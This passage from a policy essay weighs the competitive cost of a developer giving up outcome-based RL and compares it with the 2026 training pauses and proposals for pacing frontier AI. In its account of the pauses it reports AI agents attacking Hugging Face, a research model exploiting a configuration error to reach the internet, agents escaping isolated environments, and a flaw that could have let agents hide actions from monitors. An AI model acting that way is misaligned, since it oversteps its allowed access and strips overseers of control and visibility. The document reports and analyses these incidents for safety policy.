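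Ten months is therefore a rough working figure, and probably too low for a developer that avoided every kind of RL and never learned from an RL-trained model.

### What would the lag cost?

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks, he called the delay "very substantial". In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A ten-month lag, about seven times as long as that delay, could put a leading company behind all its US competitors and some of its Chinese ones.

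The company could still sell its models, but at a disadvantage. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, or about 4 to 7 in ten months. By the time the slower developer matched a rival's old model, the rival might be offering the same ability for between a seventh and a quarter of the original cost.

Anthropic has acknowledged this kind of loss. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company's stock market listing, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Investors seemed untroubled by the six-week delay, but a permanent ten-month lag would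 give them much more reason to worry. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay was reported, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

A company that falls behind may also lose influence over how others behave. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy a company's safety practices because employees and customers prefer them. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

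Amodei thinks this works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that these admissions weaken the case for staying in front, since Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence encourages its rivals to pursue it too. A company in second place might therefore lose some influence but accelerate its competitors less. Neither of them says how much influence a company would keep if it were ten months behind, when talented researchers might no longer want to join it.

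### Does the tax have to be permanent?

A developer might need to avoid heavy RL only until AI can do safety research about as well as people. Alignment researchers were debating this idea by 2024. If imitation with light RL (a small amount added at the end) can produce such an AI, copies of it could work out how to make more dangerous training methods safe before anyone has to use them. The dangers of those methods matter less if light RL can stay competitive up to higher levels of capability.

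Supporters expect the model to use steps that people can inspect, as well as its internal computation. It could write out its reasoning, use tools, divide a problem into parts and vote among several attempts. One participant in the 2024 debate gave this combination a better than 90% chance of making human workers obsolete, if developers were cautious and not racing one another.

Another guessed that RL on code was equivalent to having two to three times as much effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as if they were extra hardware. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that gain equals about four to six months of progress. He called the figure a wild guess, and it predates reasoning models, so it is weak evidence about the RL developers use now.

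The main counterexample in the debate was AlphaStar, which needed a massive amount of RL to get near the best StarCraft players. Like research, StarCraft requires long sequences of decisions. Supporters of light RL replied that the comparison was poor, because AlphaStar played a single game, had far less human data to imitate than a language model, and was easy to score. The participant who had raised AlphaStar agreed that a system can go through a lot of RL and still have learned most of what it knows by imitation.

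Later progress has not settled the disagreement in favour of light RL. The language models that have since produced new mathematics came from developers that use RL heavily, so their success does not show that a little would have been enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They do not say how much of that post-training would have to be outcome-based RL. The plan to rely on light RL could work soon if only a little is needed, but it fails if the post-training requires the heavy RL that the plan was meant to avoid.

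The plan also has a timing problem. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, expects automated safety research to help a lot but stresses that AI researchers, like human ones, need enough time to do it. A careful developer acting alone can't guarantee that time, because an AI that can do safety research can probably do capabilities research as well. If the developer is ten months behind, its rival gets an automated researcher first and can spend those ten months building more powerful models with whatever training works best.

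### What did developers give up in 2026?

Several developers slowed their own training in 2026, which gives some idea of how much delay they will accept for safety. On 18 August, about a month after revealing its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment. It used the time to secure and test its research environments and expand its monitoring.

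OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it checked its safeguards and the model's behaviour in smaller runs. It restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model with critical cybersecurity capabilities, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

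Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the inference compute that OpenAI monitored. With a fixed compute budget for monitored attempts, the company could make only 83% (1/1.2) as many as before. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, needing 20% more of it sets a developer back about one month. The stricter security also required a lot of engineering and caused "significant costs and delays" to frontier research. Many workloads were still on hold when OpenAI made its announcement.

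Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* quotes Mia Glaese of OpenAI committing the company to higher safety standards even where they affect the pace of its internal work.

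OpenAI acted again in September, pausing training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of agents look for other ways out. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their isolated environments and reached the internet. OpenAI resumed RL on 1 October after fixing the problems, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

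Training then continued without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research also reported several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

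Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Its later six-week delay affected pretraining, which a developer avoiding RL would still do. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, and was not responding to an incident. One reader of StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

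Outsiders can't check the delay, because only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to begin. *Same Song, New Ticker* also points out that the company kept releasing new models throughout the autumn. But it accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the prospectus mentioned the delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

OpenAI's two RL pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a twelfth of the estimated ten-month lag. Both companies were making RL safer, not giving it up. They accepted weeks of delay without waiting for their rivals to do the same, which is more than one might expect from premise 4. But after a pause, a developer can still use its best training method, while a developer that renounced outcome-based RL would be at a disadvantage with every new model.

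### Sharing the cost

If all the leading US developers gave up outcome-based RL together, none of them would fall behind another, but they would lose ground to China. They lead China by 6 to 12 months, so a ten-month lag would leave them between four months behind and two months ahead.

The real loss could be smaller. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in the AI Futures Project's proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, that slowing US developers would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker US models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. This applies especially to the gains from RL, since distillation can pass on many of them.

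Under an international agreement to avoid outcome-based RL, developers wouldn't fall behind competitors by giving it up, though everyone would wait longer for the benefits of more capable AI. But the agreement would be hard to enforce. Carlsmith argues that governments can restrict computing power more easily than algorithms, because AI chips come from a very specific supply chain, whereas algorithmic research is hard to monitor or prevent. A ban on outcome-based RL would restrict an algorithm, so inspectors would have to examine training code and data and decide whether fine-tuning on filtered attempts counted as outcome-based RL. The more capability RL adds, the more a company or country would gain by secretly breaking the agreement.

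Even a voluntary arrangement among developers may be difficult. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes how Altman took employees through three proposals under discussion in the industry, and predicts that OpenAI will soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

### Would the pacing proposals make the tax affordable?

Between August and December 2026, developers and researchers published several plans for "pacing", or deliberately slowing, frontier AI. In August, Lifland and colleagues set out four options for the US government. It could order a temporary pause on improving frontier models. It could require developers to spend at least, say, 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on published safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. It could stop them from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its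 training ended. Or it could set a maximum level of risk, with independent assessors deciding whether each company was below it.

In November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and not exceed them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Amodei proposed laws requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded outside evaluators. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and governments to be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

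| Proposal | What it limits | Effect on outcome-based RL |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All improvement of frontier models | Stops it, along with other training |
| Compute shares | Compute left for improving models | Makes it compete with other research for at most 5% |
| Waiting periods | Use of new models in AI research | None directly |
| Perplexity limit | How well base models predict text | None directly |
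| Blocking dangerous models | Training or release of particular models | Depends on the model's risk |
| Maximum risk | Each company's estimated risk | Depends on the assessors' view of RL |

None of these proposals singles out RL, and a perplexity limit might even encourage more of it. If developers aren't allowed to improve their base models, they have a reason to put more effort into post-training, and Larsen and colleagues think this could be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They support the proposal as a first step but say a lasting slowdown would need other restrictions too.

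Perplexity is also awkward to regulate. Larsen and colleagues point out that a developer could train an otherwise capable model never to write the letter Z, which would make its perplexity infinite. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their perplexity per token look lower.

The waiting periods are short compared with the lag. Lifland (2026) modelled their effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, assuming that the longer one began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model.

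| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, if kept up | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. By the same model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because the company's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

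Waiting periods would do little to close the gap between developers with and without RL, because they would apply to both. A fixed ceiling on capability would do more. If training without RL could reach the ceiling, avoiding RL would delay a developer but not leave it at a lasting disadvantage. Suppose no company could go above a certain level for two years, and a developer without RL could reach that level ten months after its rivals. It would then compete on equal terms for the remaining 14 months.

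Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much slowing down is needed. Amodei considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement, because he expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. A slowdown on that scale would give developers much more time to use a slower training method.

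Of these plans, a limit on risk comes closest to rewarding developers for giving up RL. Lifland and colleagues say that companies under such a limit would have a reason to agree on algorithms that were safer but ten times less efficient, because each company's risk would fall. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a tenfold loss of efficiency would set companies back about a year, slightly more than the estimated lag. But the policy would favour RL-free training only if assessors could show that such training was safer at the same level of capability. They would also need to measure risk precisely. Lifland and colleagues' example of a limit, less than 1% existential risk per month, would still allow up to about 11% over a year.
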